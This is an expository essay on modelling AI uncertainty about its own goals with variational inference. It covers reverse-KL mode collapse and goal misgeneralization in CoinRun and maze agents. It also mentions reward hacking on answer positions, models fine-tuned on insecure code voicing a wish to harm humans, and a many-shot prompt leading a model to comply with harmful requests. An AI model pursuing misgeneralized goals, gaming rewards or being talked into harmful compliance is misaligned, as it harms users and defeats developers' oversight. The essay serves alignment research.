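# Variational inference as a model of how AI systems misjudge uncertainty about their goals

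## Unknown goals and the basics of variational inference

Variational inference is a method from statistics and machine learning for approximating a probability distribution that is too hard to compute exactly. The statistician picks a family of simpler distributions, such as bell curves, and searches it for the member closest to the original. The search is usually fast, but the result can only be as accurate as the best member of the family. It may capture only one of several possibilities, and it may overstate or understate the remaining uncertainty.

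An AI system can be uncertain about its goals. An engineer who builds a household robot cannot write down everything its owners care about, so the robot has to infer what they want from their behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this a design principle in 2019. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) summarise his proposal in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

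A related uncertainty concerns goals that a system has already acquired. Several different goals could produce the behaviour that developers reward in training, so the developers, or the system itself if it models its own workings, may have to work out which goal the system pursues. In either case, the ideal answer is a probability distribution over possible goals, given the evidence. That distribution is almost always too hard to compute exactly, so variational inference is used to approximate it.

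### Goals as reward functions

Researchers usually represent a goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to outcomes or actions. The reward function is part of a Markov decision process, which also includes a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and often a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The optimal Q-value of an action is the expected total reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterward.

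Many reward functions have a simple form. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, write the reward of a trajectory (the whole path an agent takes) as a weighted sum of features:

r(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is the trajectory, each φ measures a feature of it, such as how much grass the robot crossed, and each weight w is the importance of that feature. Learning the goal means learning the weights.

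An agent's behaviour rarely determines which reward function produced it. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives an example with four states. In state 1, the expert keeps choosing an action that leads back to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to states 2 and 3 with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any one of these three states would explain the choices about equally well. Bajgar and colleagues point out that several reward functions can fit the behaviour equally well even in the limit of many demonstrations. Because of this ambiguity, Ramachandran and Amir argued for using a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess.

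### Bayes' rule over reward functions

Bayes' rule gives that distribution. Write r for a reward function and D for the data, for example a record of what a person chose. Then

p(r | D) = p(D | r) p(r) / p(D)

The prior p(r) is how plausible each reward function r was before the data came in. The likelihood p(D | r) is the probability of these choices if r were the true reward. Multiplying the two and dividing by p(D), called the evidence, gives the posterior p(r | D), or the reward posterior.

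The likelihood needs a model of how people choose, and most work in the field uses the Boltzmann model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set it out in general form. If a person picks option c from a set of options, the model assigns that pick the probability

P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. Better options are exponentially more likely, but the person sometimes errs. The coefficient β measures how reliable the person is: *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes it as a dial between completely random choice at zero and perfectly optimal choice at infinity. When there are only two options the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. For an expert who acts step by step, Ramachandran and Amir put the Q-value in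 the exponent in place of the reward, because a good step may pay off only later.

For example, a robot might start with two equally likely candidate reward functions. One gives 1 to a path around a rug and 0 to a path across it, and the other does the reverse. A person then walks around the rug. With β at 1, the rug-avoiding reward makes that choice 73% likely and the rug-crossing reward makes it 27% likely, so the posterior probability of the rug-avoiding reward rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Three such choices bring it to 0.95. With β at 0.1, one choice would raise it only to about 0.52, because the choices of someone who acts almost at random reveal little about the reward.

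Jeon and colleagues fit a wide range of human behaviour into this scheme. They treat a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown. They treat switching a robot off as a choice to have it stop rather than carry on, which is evidence that the robot's plan had a low reward. What a choice reveals depends on how the options differ. In one of their illustrations, a person compares two paths to the same goal, one over a rug and one around it. Choosing the path around the rug rules out rewards that favour the rug, but it gives no information about how much the person values reaching the goal.

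Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann model as the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for a person whose choices are, on average, within some fixed margin of the best. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* urges researchers to look for alternatives, such as random-utility models, in which people maximise a randomly perturbed version of their utility. This dispute has limited bearing on approximation. If real people do not choose as the model assumes, even the exact posterior is wrong, and variational inference adds errors of its own.

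### Why exact answers are out of reach

The numerator in Bayes' rule is easy to write down for any one reward function. The trouble lies in the denominator, which adds up the numerator over every reward function there is:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | r) p(r) dr

A computer that tries ten values for each weight has to check 100 combinations for two weights and 10²⁰ for twenty. This difficulty is common across Bayesian statistics. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016), a standard review of the subject, gives the example of a model that sorts n data points into K clusters, for which the evidence is a sum of Kⁿ terms.

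Reward functions make the problem harder, because computing even a single term takes a lot of computation. The likelihood of an expert's action under a candidate reward depends on the optimal Q-values for that reward, and finding those means solving a whole planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function that a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer really wanted, so their likelihood also has its own normalising constant, which covers every reward function the designer might have written instead. Each of those again requires planning. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable.

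Bajgar and colleagues say that exact solutions exist in a few special cases, and that all other cases require approximation. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that even the simplest version of the problem requires approximation.

### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the integral with a search. The user first chooses a variational family, a set of distributions that are easy to handle. It might contain every Gaussian, or only those in which the unknowns are independent, which is the mean-field approximation. The user then looks for the member q closest to the posterior p.

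"Closest" needs a definition, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It comes in two directions. Reverse KL averages the mismatch over q:

KL(q||p) = E_q[log q(r) − log p(r)]

Forward KL averages it over p:

KL(p||q) = E_p[log p(r) − log q(r)]

E_q denotes an average over reward functions drawn from q, and E_p an average over those drawn from p. Both divergences are zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise, but their values can differ greatly. Suppose p gives two goals a probability of one half each, while q puts all its probability on one of them. The reverse KL is then log 2, or about 0.69, but the forward KL is infinite because q assigns zero probability to a goal that has probability one half under p.

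Reverse KL penalizes q for putting probability where p has little, but penalizes it only weakly for missing regions where p has more, so a fit by reverse KL can drop whole peaks of the posterior. Forward KL penalizes these omissions more strongly. Most variational inference still uses reverse KL because it requires an average over q, which is chosen to be easy to sample from, while forward KL requires an average over p, which can't be computed.

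One obstacle remains. The formula for reverse KL contains the posterior, and the posterior contains the unknown evidence p(D). A short derivation gets around this. Start from the definition, with the posterior as the target:

KL(q || p(r | D)) = E_q[log q(r)] − E_q[log p(r | D)]

The posterior equals p(r, D) / p(D), where p(r, D) is the likelihood times the prior. Substituting gives

KL(q || p(r | D)) = E_q[log q(r)] − E_q[log p(r, D)] + log p(D)

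Now define ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(r, D)] − E_q[log q(r)] and rearrange:

log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q || p(r | D))

ELBO is short for evidence lower bound. The KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can never exceed log p(D). Because log p(D) does not depend on q, any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The ELBO involves only the likelihood, the prior and q, all of which are available.

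The rug example can serve as a check. After one choice, the true posterior is 0.73 to 0.27 and the evidence is 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.693. If q stays at 0.5 to 0.5, the ELBO is −0.813 and the KL divergence is 0.120, which add up to the log evidence of −0.693.

In practice a computer draws samples from the current q, uses them to estimate the ELBO and its slope, adjusts the parameters of q to push the estimate up, and repeats. Blei and colleagues also rewrite the ELBO in a form that shows what the search is trading off:

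ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | r)] − KL(q || p(r))

The first term favours reward functions that explain the data well. The second holds q near the prior.

A rising ELBO shows that a fit has improved, but because log p(D) is unknown, even a high ELBO does not show how large the remaining KL divergence is. Margossian (2026), in a set of lecture notes titled *Variational Inference*, gives an example in which the approximation works well. In a small model of an influenza outbreak, a mean-field fit puts the disease's reproduction number at 3.29 with a standard deviation of 0.267, and a slower sampling method gives 3.23 and 0.276. But Margossian warns that a converged search has found, at best, the closest member of the family. If the family is too restrictive, even that member may be a poor match.

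### Other methods of approximation

Several other methods tackle the same problem.

- The MAP estimate is the single most probable value under the posterior, with no uncertainty attached, and Ramachandran and Amir caution that it can be unrepresentative when the posterior has several peaks.
- The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the MAP estimate and sets its width from the curvature of the log posterior at that point.
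- Expectation propagation builds up an approximation one factor of the posterior at a time, using forward KL at each step, which for a Gaussian means matching averages and variances.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a long random walk through the possibilities whose stopping points, given enough time, become samples from the true posterior, so it is slower than variational inference but has a guarantee that variational inference lacks.
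- Amortised inference trains one network to output approximate posteriors directly, so that a new case needs no fresh optimisation.

Blei and colleagues note that some authors use "variational inference" broadly enough to include expectation propagation and the Laplace approximation. The narrower meaning, an explicit search through a family of distributions, usually by minimizing reverse KL divergence, is more helpful here because the direction of the divergence strongly affects the result.

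### A coin at the right-hand end

A well-known experiment gives a simple example of an unknown goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication with the same outcome.

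In the terms above, the agent's reward function has two unknown weights, *a* on reaching the coin and *b* on reaching the right-hand end. In training the two events always happen together, so a successful run scores *a + b* and any other run scores nothing. Adding some amount to *a* and subtracting it from *b* leaves the score of every training run unchanged, so training constrains *a + b* but hardly constrains *a − b*. This pattern is well known in regression, where only the sum of two coefficients is identifiable if their predictors always move together. *Collinearity of predictors in regressions*, a chapter in the user's guide to the statistical programming language Stan, describes the result as a ridge in the posterior, a long, narrow crest along which all combinations fit the data equally well.

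Some numbers make the ridge concrete. Suppose that, before training, *a* and *b* are independent Gaussian unknowns with a variance of 1.9 each. Their sum and their difference then both have a variance of 3.8. Suppose further that the whole of training is worth one noisy measurement of *a + b*, with a noise variance of about 0.21. For Gaussians, the reciprocals of the variances add up, so the new variance of the sum is

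1 / (1/3.8 + 1/0.21) ≈ 0.2

The variance of the difference stays at 3.8. Converting back to the separate weights gives each a variance of (0.2 + 3.8)/4 = 1, and a covariance between them of (0.2 − 3.8)/4 = −0.9. The posterior is thus a Gaussian in which *a* and *b* each have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.9. (A Boltzmann likelihood would produce only a roughly Gaussian posterior. The exact Gaussian keeps the arithmetic simple, and it means that the right answer is known.)

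The strong negative correlation means that if the coin matters more than expected, the right-hand end must matter less. Across the ridge, the standard deviation of *a + b* is about 0.45, so the value of a successful training run is fairly well known. Along the ridge, the standard deviation of *a − b* is about 1.95. If the coin is moved to the left and the agent can reach only one of the two places, going for the coin earns *a* and going right earns *b*, so the decision depends entirely on *a − b*, which training left uncertain. Even if the posterior mean of *a* were one point higher than that of *b*, the right-hand end would still have about a 30% chance of being worth more.

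This posterior describes what an ideal reasoner should conclude from the training record. Langosco and colleagues did not build their agents to keep a distribution over *a* and *b*, and the agents' run to the right does not show how certain they were. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a planner that does keep such a distribution. They start from the idea that reward functions which lead to similar behaviour in training should count as equally likely. In one of their tests, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about some cells, which one read as grass and the other as the target. An agent that took its written reward literally went to those cells. The agent that kept its uncertainty and planned cautiously around it went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

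More varied training can also reduce the uncertainty itself. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it. In the replication, an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Only levels like these, where reaching the coin and reaching the end are different events, provide evidence about the difference between the two weights, *a − b*.

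## The argument that AI systems may misjudge their goals in the same way

An AI system that relied on something like variational inference to work out what to pursue could inherit that method's errors. How likely this is depends on what "uncertain about its goals" means, and the phrase has at least four possible meanings.

### Four meanings of uncertainty about goals

*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes an assistant that chooses a flight for a user, Alice, without knowing how she weighs cost against time. Small changes to the example can make any one of the four kinds of uncertainty large while the other three stay small.

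- The system may be uncertain what it ought to pursue, given the evidence from people. This is the original case. Several trade-offs between cost and time are plausible, so the reward posterior is wide, and the sensible course is to ask Alice before booking. Yet the assistant and its developers can both be sure that its goal is to serve Alice, and it can behave identically every time, by asking.
- The system may be uncertain what its own goals are. Suppose Alice has said that only price matters, and the developers have watched the assistant take the cheapest flight thousands of times. If she asks which rule it follows, its self-estimate may still give equal weight to price, speed and airline, because nothing in its training taught it to describe itself.
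- Outside observers may be uncertain what its goals are. Suppose the cheapest flight was also the fastest in every test. The developers then can't tell which of the two the assistant pursues, even if Alice has asked for low fares and the assistant always picks them and correctly reports that it does.
- The system's behaviour may be random. If two flights are equally cheap, the assistant might choose between them with a virtual coin toss. Its choice is unpredictable, but nobody is in any doubt that it wants the lowest fare.

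Langosco and colleagues express an observer's uncertainty about an agent as a posterior, which they derive by applying Bayes' rule to the agent's observed path. This posterior is the observer's, so it can be wide even when the agent itself has no distribution.

The argument below is about the distributions that the system itself holds over what it ought to pursue and what its own goals are. Observers' beliefs and random behaviour are only weak evidence of these distributions. For example, an assistant that always books the cheapest flight might hold a narrow posterior, a wide one that favours low fares on average, or no posterior at all.

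### The argument in five premises

No one seems to have published the whole argument. The version below combines premises from separate work on reward learning, approximate inference and the training of language models.

1. The system holds something that works as a distribution over possible goals.
2. This distribution is the best fit within a restricted family, not the exact posterior.
3. Reverse KL, or something like it, determines which fit is best.
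4. The distribution is therefore too narrow, drops possible goals, or ignores how the unknowns depend on one another.
5. The error changes what the system does.

The most closely related paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), simulates a robot that decides whether to defer to a person. It compares several approximations to the robot's posterior over that person's preferences. But the robot is designed to have an explicit posterior, and none of the approximations uses reverse KL. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) connects goals with mode-seeking, the tendency of reverse KL to settle on one peak, by encoding an agent's goals in the variational distribution. However, the designer supplies those goals, and mode-seeking affects how the agent pursues them.

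Premise 1 is true of some systems by design, such as the planner that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built to keep a posterior over reward functions. For language models, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the best case for it. A model that learns to predict text by many people and about many characters learns to simulate those characters, or personas, and their goals. Further training supplies evidence about one character, the Assistant. Under the persona selection model, each training example raises the weight of hypotheses about the Assistant that predict that example and lowers the weight of the others, producing "a posterior distribution over Assistant personas".

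This would explain why models trained to write insecure code have gone on to express a desire to harm humans, and why the effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. The code is much the same in both cases, but it is evidence of malice only when the model writes it unasked. The main objection, discussed below, is that a trained network may have a single goal rather than a distribution over goals.

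Premise 2 rests on the cost of exact inference over goals. Any real system has to approximate, but that doesn't mean its family must be restrictive. A write-up titled *kl collapse* points out that language models are flexible enough to represent distributions with several peaks. And *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) describes a network that infers the goal behind a demonstration by treating each step as a separate piece of evidence. This looks like a severe simplification, yet the paper derives that the family still contains the true posterior. (It calls the method mean-field, but the independence is between steps of the demonstration, not between unknown parts of the goal.)

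The case for premise 3 is partly practical. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that reverse KL is usually the easier direction to compute. The premise may also be linked to language models, since *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets a common way of fine-tuning them as a form of inference. But forward KL is also practical when designers can generate their own examples. To train the goal-inference network just described, they sample a goal, run a policy that pursues it, and train the network to give that goal a high probability, which minimises forward KL. Premise 3 also depends on premise 2, because both directions of KL have the same best fit if the family is flexible enough to contain the exact posterior.

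Premise 4 is the most secure, because it follows from known mathematics if the earlier premises hold. The size of the errors depends on the posterior. If the posterior has a single compact peak, a simple family may fit it well, as in the influenza example. The posterior over the two CoinRun weights has only one peak, a long ridge, so an approximation can't miss a separate mode, but it could still ignore the correlation between the weights.

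As for premise 5, a system that overrules a person's recommendation expects a better outcome from doing so. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a critique of systems that learn a person's reward function by cooperating with them, points out that the guarantee behind this expectation requires a correct posterior. If the prior or the system's set of candidate reward functions is wrong, the posterior may not converge on the truth, and overruling the person can make things worse. But a somewhat wrong posterior can still recommend the same action as a correct one. In the simulations of the off-switch problem, a robot with only a MAP estimate never deferred, while robots that represented uncertainty in various ways made similar decisions.

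### What the CoinRun agents pursued

If training gives a network a single goal, premise 1 fails and the other premises do not apply. The developers may be unsure which goal the network has, but the network itself would contain no distribution over goals that could be too narrow. The CoinRun agents are a good test of this objection because researchers have examined their behaviour in unusual detail.

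Langosco and colleagues trained their agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. The training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. To find out what the critic had learned to value, the researchers compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

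They then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there or gone back. But in all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. The two components of the agent had thus learned different substitutes for the coin, but there is no sign that either component weighed several goals by their probability.

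In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested an agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that ignored its surroundings and only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, and the researchers attributed the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and other hazards. In one level the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. If the agent had given even modest weight to the coin, it would have had a reason to turn back once it reached the wall, though it had also had little reason to practise going left during training.

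The same researchers built another agent that holds more than one hypothesis. It explored 50 levels with the coin in new places, without receiving rewards, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A cautious version, which maximised the average of the two, got the coin in 65.42% of levels. Another version showed a person an image typical of each hypothesis and asked which was right. After this single bit of feedback and 100,000 more training steps in the new levels, it got the coin 71.70% of the time. Because of the extra experience, the improvement can't all be due to holding two hypotheses. But the feedback was useful only because the agent had a second hypothesis to select.

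Later work explains how ordinary training can settle on the wrong goal even if nothing in the agent compares possible goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a mouse that should find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. If scores in each level are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that always heads for the corner falls short of the best possible score by at most 1 in levels where the cheese is elsewhere. If those levels make up a fraction α of training, its average shortfall is at most α. Training that accepts any policy within ε of the best average score can therefore accept this agent whenever α ≤ ε.

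Their remedy is an adversary that selects the levels where the agent's score is furthest below the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese is then given more and more levels in which the cheese is not in the corner. This rules out the failure in theory and made it less common in experiments.

Language models can settle on the wrong goal in much the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer was always option A in a biased training set, and the model learned to pursue the answer's position even though every training example was correct. Correct labels also don't guarantee an honest system. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that a system trained on them might learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human would give, since both policies are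 optimal in training.

### One training run as a single sample

A network with one goal is more like a single sample from a posterior, or a MAP estimate, than like the limiting case of premise 4, where the posterior is so narrow that only one possibility remains. This difference has practical consequences.

Suppose the training evidence implies a 70% probability that the goal is the coin and a 30% probability that it is the right-hand end. If each training run draws one goal from this posterior, about 70 of 100 runs will produce agents that seek the coin. If each run instead finds the most probable goal, all 100 will. No individual agent represents the 70% or the 30% in either case.

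A system whose posterior is much too narrow might put 99% on the right-hand end and 1% on the coin. If it then observes something that is 1,000 times more likely if the goal is the coin than if it is the right-hand end, Bayes' rule raises the coin's probability to about 91%. A system that has kept only one goal can't make this correction, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, so its developers have to train it again.

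There is evidence that training resembles sampling, at least in some settings. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) estimated how often stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training networks, arrives at each function that fits the data. These frequencies correlated strongly with the functions' Bayesian posterior probabilities, although settings such as the learning rate also had some effect. A sample can differ from the best-fitting solution. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that the chance of sampling from a given minimum of the training loss depends on the total posterior probability around it, so a broad minimum can be more likely to be sampled than a deeper, narrower one.

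*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) gives the clearest example with goals. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the random seed, which set the initial network weights and the training levels. When offered a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others the gem. A screen makes yellow from red and green, and the researchers suggest that agents that had learned to detect the goal by its green component preferred the green line. In a larger experiment with 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one agent both remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

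Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun results were more uniform, with the same behaviour across several seeds. That would fit either a MAP estimate or samples from a posterior that strongly favours one policy. Variation between runs doesn't prove that training samples from a posterior, because a reverse-KL fit with random starting points can also settle on different modes. But each such fit produces a distribution with some width, and nobody has shown that the CoinRun agents contain one.

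*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with a posterior that weights policies by their regret (how far they fall short of the best score) and a measure of their complexity. The posterior can favor a simpler policy with a worse score if the reduction in complexity is greater than the extra regret multiplied by n/log n, where n is the amount of data. As n grows, the score counts for more.

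Agents trained in a version of the maze where the cheese was often, but not always, in the top-left corner. They first moved up and left at random, then headed for the corner and picked up cheese on the way if they could, and finally went straight to the cheese. Mean estimates of complexity rose from 28 to 126 to 329 across these three stages. If training had ended in the middle stage, the agent would have had the wrong goal. But this posterior ranges over all the parameter settings the network could have had. It describes where training is likely to end up, and the resulting network doesn't have access to it.

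Developers can recover some of the missing distribution by training many networks. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* discusses a scheme that repeats training 100 times, acts only when the resulting networks agree, and otherwise requests feedback. However, the runs may all fail in the same way. If the CoinRun agents are as consistent as they appear, an ensemble of them would agree on running right and never request feedback about the coin. The bias shared by the runs would make the ensemble's distribution far too narrow, even without reverse KL.

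### Networks that may hold more than one goal

Describing a network as having one goal is also too simple. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, most of them on one object and then another. They then offered the agents a choice between two objects, for 276 different pairs, and used some of the results to give each object a score. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second.

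These agents seem to have had graded preferences over many objects, but an agent can have graded preferences without being uncertain about its goals. For example, a single reward function can give crosses a weight of 2 and red objects a weight of 1, and an agent can follow it without doubting either weight. Brown and Young's scores come from the Boltzmann model, so the frequencies measure randomness in behaviour, not whether the agents were unsure which object was the true goal.

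Language models fit premise 1 better, because their apparent goals can change with new evidence, without further training. According to Marks and colleagues, information in a conversation further updates the distribution over personas. For example, a model may comply with a request it would normally refuse after a long prompt filled with cases in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests. They take these cases to be overwhelming evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. We would not expect this change from a model with a single fixed goal, unless that goal was something like continuing the pattern in the text.

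Other descriptions of the same models give less support to the premise. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes one default Assistant character that dominates after training, which could leave little of the original distribution. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the possibility that the Assistant is a patchwork of fragments from many speakers, with values that nobody intended. A patchwork can contain several goals without assigning a probability to any of them. Even if Marks and colleagues are right about the distribution, it is primarily a prediction of what a character will say. It would count as uncertainty about goals only if the model also used it that way when choosing actions.

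The objection also does not apply to the self-estimate. A network with a single fixed goal could still represent or report what that goal is, and be unsure or wrong about it, just as a person can misjudge their own motives. For a self-estimate, premise 1 requires only that the network have a distribution over descriptions of itself. Language models can describe themselves, unlike the CoinRun agents.

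## How an approximation settles on one possible goal

The formula for reverse KL shows why an approximation can drop a possible goal. The penalty for dropping it depends only on how probable the goal was.

### What reverse KL penalises

Written as an integral, reverse KL is

KL(q||p) = ∫ q(r) [log q(r) − log p(r)] dr

Each reward function r contributes q(r) times the natural logarithm of q(r)/p(r) to the integral. Suppose q has a density of 0.1 at some r where p has only 0.001. The contribution is 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46. If the two densities are swapped, so that q is low where p is high, the contribution is 0.001 × ln 0.01, or about −0.005. Giving little density to a reward function where p is high therefore barely affects the integral, because q(r) is close to zero there.

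The penalty for an omission is indirect. Because q must sum to 1, any probability missing from one region must appear in another, where it makes q larger than p.

For two well-separated modes, this penalty has a simple form. Write the posterior as

p(r) = w p₁(r) + (1 − w) p₂(r)

where p₁ and p₂ describe the two modes and w is the weight of the first. Suppose that q matches the first mode exactly, so that q = p₁. Wherever q has any appreciable probability, p₂ is close to zero, and so p(r) ≈ w q(r). The bracket in the integral is then

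log q(r) − log [w q(r)] = −log w

This is the same for every r that matters, so its average over q is the same too:

KL(q||p) ≈ −ln w

| Weight of the mode that q keeps | Probability that q drops | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. If a posterior has a single Gaussian peak and the approximation's standard deviation is 10% too large, the reverse KL is also about 0.01 nats. Reverse KL therefore penalizes leaving out a goal with a probability of 1% about as much as getting the width of one peak slightly wrong.

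The stakes appear nowhere in the penalty. A household robot might assign a 1% probability to the hypothesis that its owner would regard a vacuumed rug as a disaster, and another 1% to the hypothesis that she slightly prefers the kitchen done first. Dropping either one costs 0.01 nats. (Loss-calibrated inference changes the objective to take the consequences of errors into account.)

### Which mode survives

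If q can match either mode equally well, the heavier mode gives the better fit, because −ln w is smaller when w is larger. The best approximation therefore changes abruptly when one goal's weight overtakes the other's. If the first goal's weight falls from 51% to 49%, and the second's rises from 49% to 51%, nearly all of the approximation's probability moves from the first goal to the second. If the search finds the best fit each time, one more human choice could be enough to cause this reversal.

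Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, prove a more general version for the mean-field approximation. Let a₁ and a₂ be the smallest reverse KL with which the family can match each mode on its own. If the modes are completely separate, the best fit keeps the first mode when w is above

w* = 1 / (1 + exp(a₂ − a₁))

and the second when w is below it. If both modes are equally easy to match, the threshold is one half. But if the first mode has an awkward shape that costs one extra nat to match, the threshold rises to 0.73. At a weight of 0.7, the approximation would then discard the more probable goal because the less probable one has a more convenient shape.

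The proof also explains why mean-field approximations are so prone to this error. Suppose either the coin is worth a lot and the right-hand end little, or the other way round. A mean-field approximation treats the two weights as independent, so if it allowed both high and low values for each, it would also have to allow both being high or both being low, which the posterior rules out. Reverse KL heavily penalizes these impossible combinations, so the best fit covers only one of the two possible ones. A better search algorithm would not help, because the best fit itself has this error.

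### A worked example with two goals

The CoinRun posterior had only one peak. For an example with two peaks, suppose the game's designers left a note saying that one of the two events is worth about three points more than the other, without specifying which. Let the posterior over *a − b* be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, one centred on +3 (the coin is worth more) and one on −3 (the right-hand end is worth more).

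The variational family consists of all single Gaussians, so no member can match the posterior. Three candidates stand out. The first matches the mode at +3. The second is centred on zero and has a variance of about 7.5, which minimises reverse KL for a Gaussian centred there. The third has the posterior's mean of 0 and variance of 10.

| Approximation | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) | Probability that the coin is worth more |
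|---|---|---|---|
| One mode: mean 3, variance 1 | 0.69 | 8.31 | 99.9% |
| Best centred Gaussian: mean 0, variance 7.5 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 50% |
| Moment-matched Gaussian: mean 0, variance 10 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 50% |

Reverse KL is lower for the Gaussian on one mode. It would be just as low for a Gaussian on the other mode, at −3, so which one the search finds depends on where it starts. An agent using this approximation would be 99.9% sure that the coin is worth more, although the evidence gives even odds.

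Minimising forward KL gives the moment-matched Gaussian, which covers both modes and gets the even odds right, but peaks at zero, where the coin and the right-hand end are worth the same. The Gaussian gives about 25% probability to differences of less than one point, while the posterior gives them about 2%. An agent that acted on this fit's most probable value would pursue a compromise that neither hypothesis supports.

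### Overlapping modes and richer families

In the example, minimising reverse KL drops a mode only when the modes are far enough apart. The divergence from covering both modes grows with the size of the gap that q has to fill, while the divergence from keeping one can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With modes at +4 and −4, the best centred Gaussian has a divergence of 1.87 nats, so keeping one mode gives a better fit. With modes at +2 and −2, the divergence is only 0.23 nats, so the broad Gaussian fits better even though the posterior still has two peaks. The switch comes at about ±2.8.

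Sheng and colleagues found a similar dependence on distance when they fitted mean-field approximations to two equal Gaussians in a plane, centred on (m, m) and (−m, −m), for m equal to 1, 2 and 3. The loss of a mode was prominent at m = 3, where the surviving mode also depended on where the search began.

A richer family can remove the conflict. If q is allowed to be a mixture of two Gaussians, it can match the example's posterior exactly, making the KL divergence zero in both directions. If q still lost a mode, it would be because the search failed to find the objective's minimum, rather than because of the objective itself.

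Such failures do happen. Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to another mixture of two Gaussians by following the slope of reverse KL downhill. They found two ways to lose a mode:

- With the weights of the mixture held fixed, both components can move to the same mode. Once the modes are far enough apart, this becomes a stable resting point, and the starting position determines whether the search ends there.
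- With the weights free to change, one component settles on a mode and the weight of the other shrinks towards zero. The slope that moves a component is proportional to its weight, so the shrinking component also slows down before it can reach the second mode. If the modes are fairly close it eventually recovers, but the delay grows exponentially with the square of the distance. Beyond a critical distance it never recovers.

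Normalizing flows, neural networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one, showed the same pattern. A flow captured both modes when each was 2.5 standard deviations from the centre, but only one at 3.1. The critical distance also fell as the number of dimensions rose, which suggests the problem could be worse for reward functions with many weights. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) notes that reverse-KL methods often cover only a few modes even when the approximation can represent more, and identifies better training of flows and mixtures as future work for amortised inference.

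This affects premise 2 of the argument, which requires a restricted family. A large network may be able to represent every plausible goal and still end up with only one, because the search stops at a local optimum.

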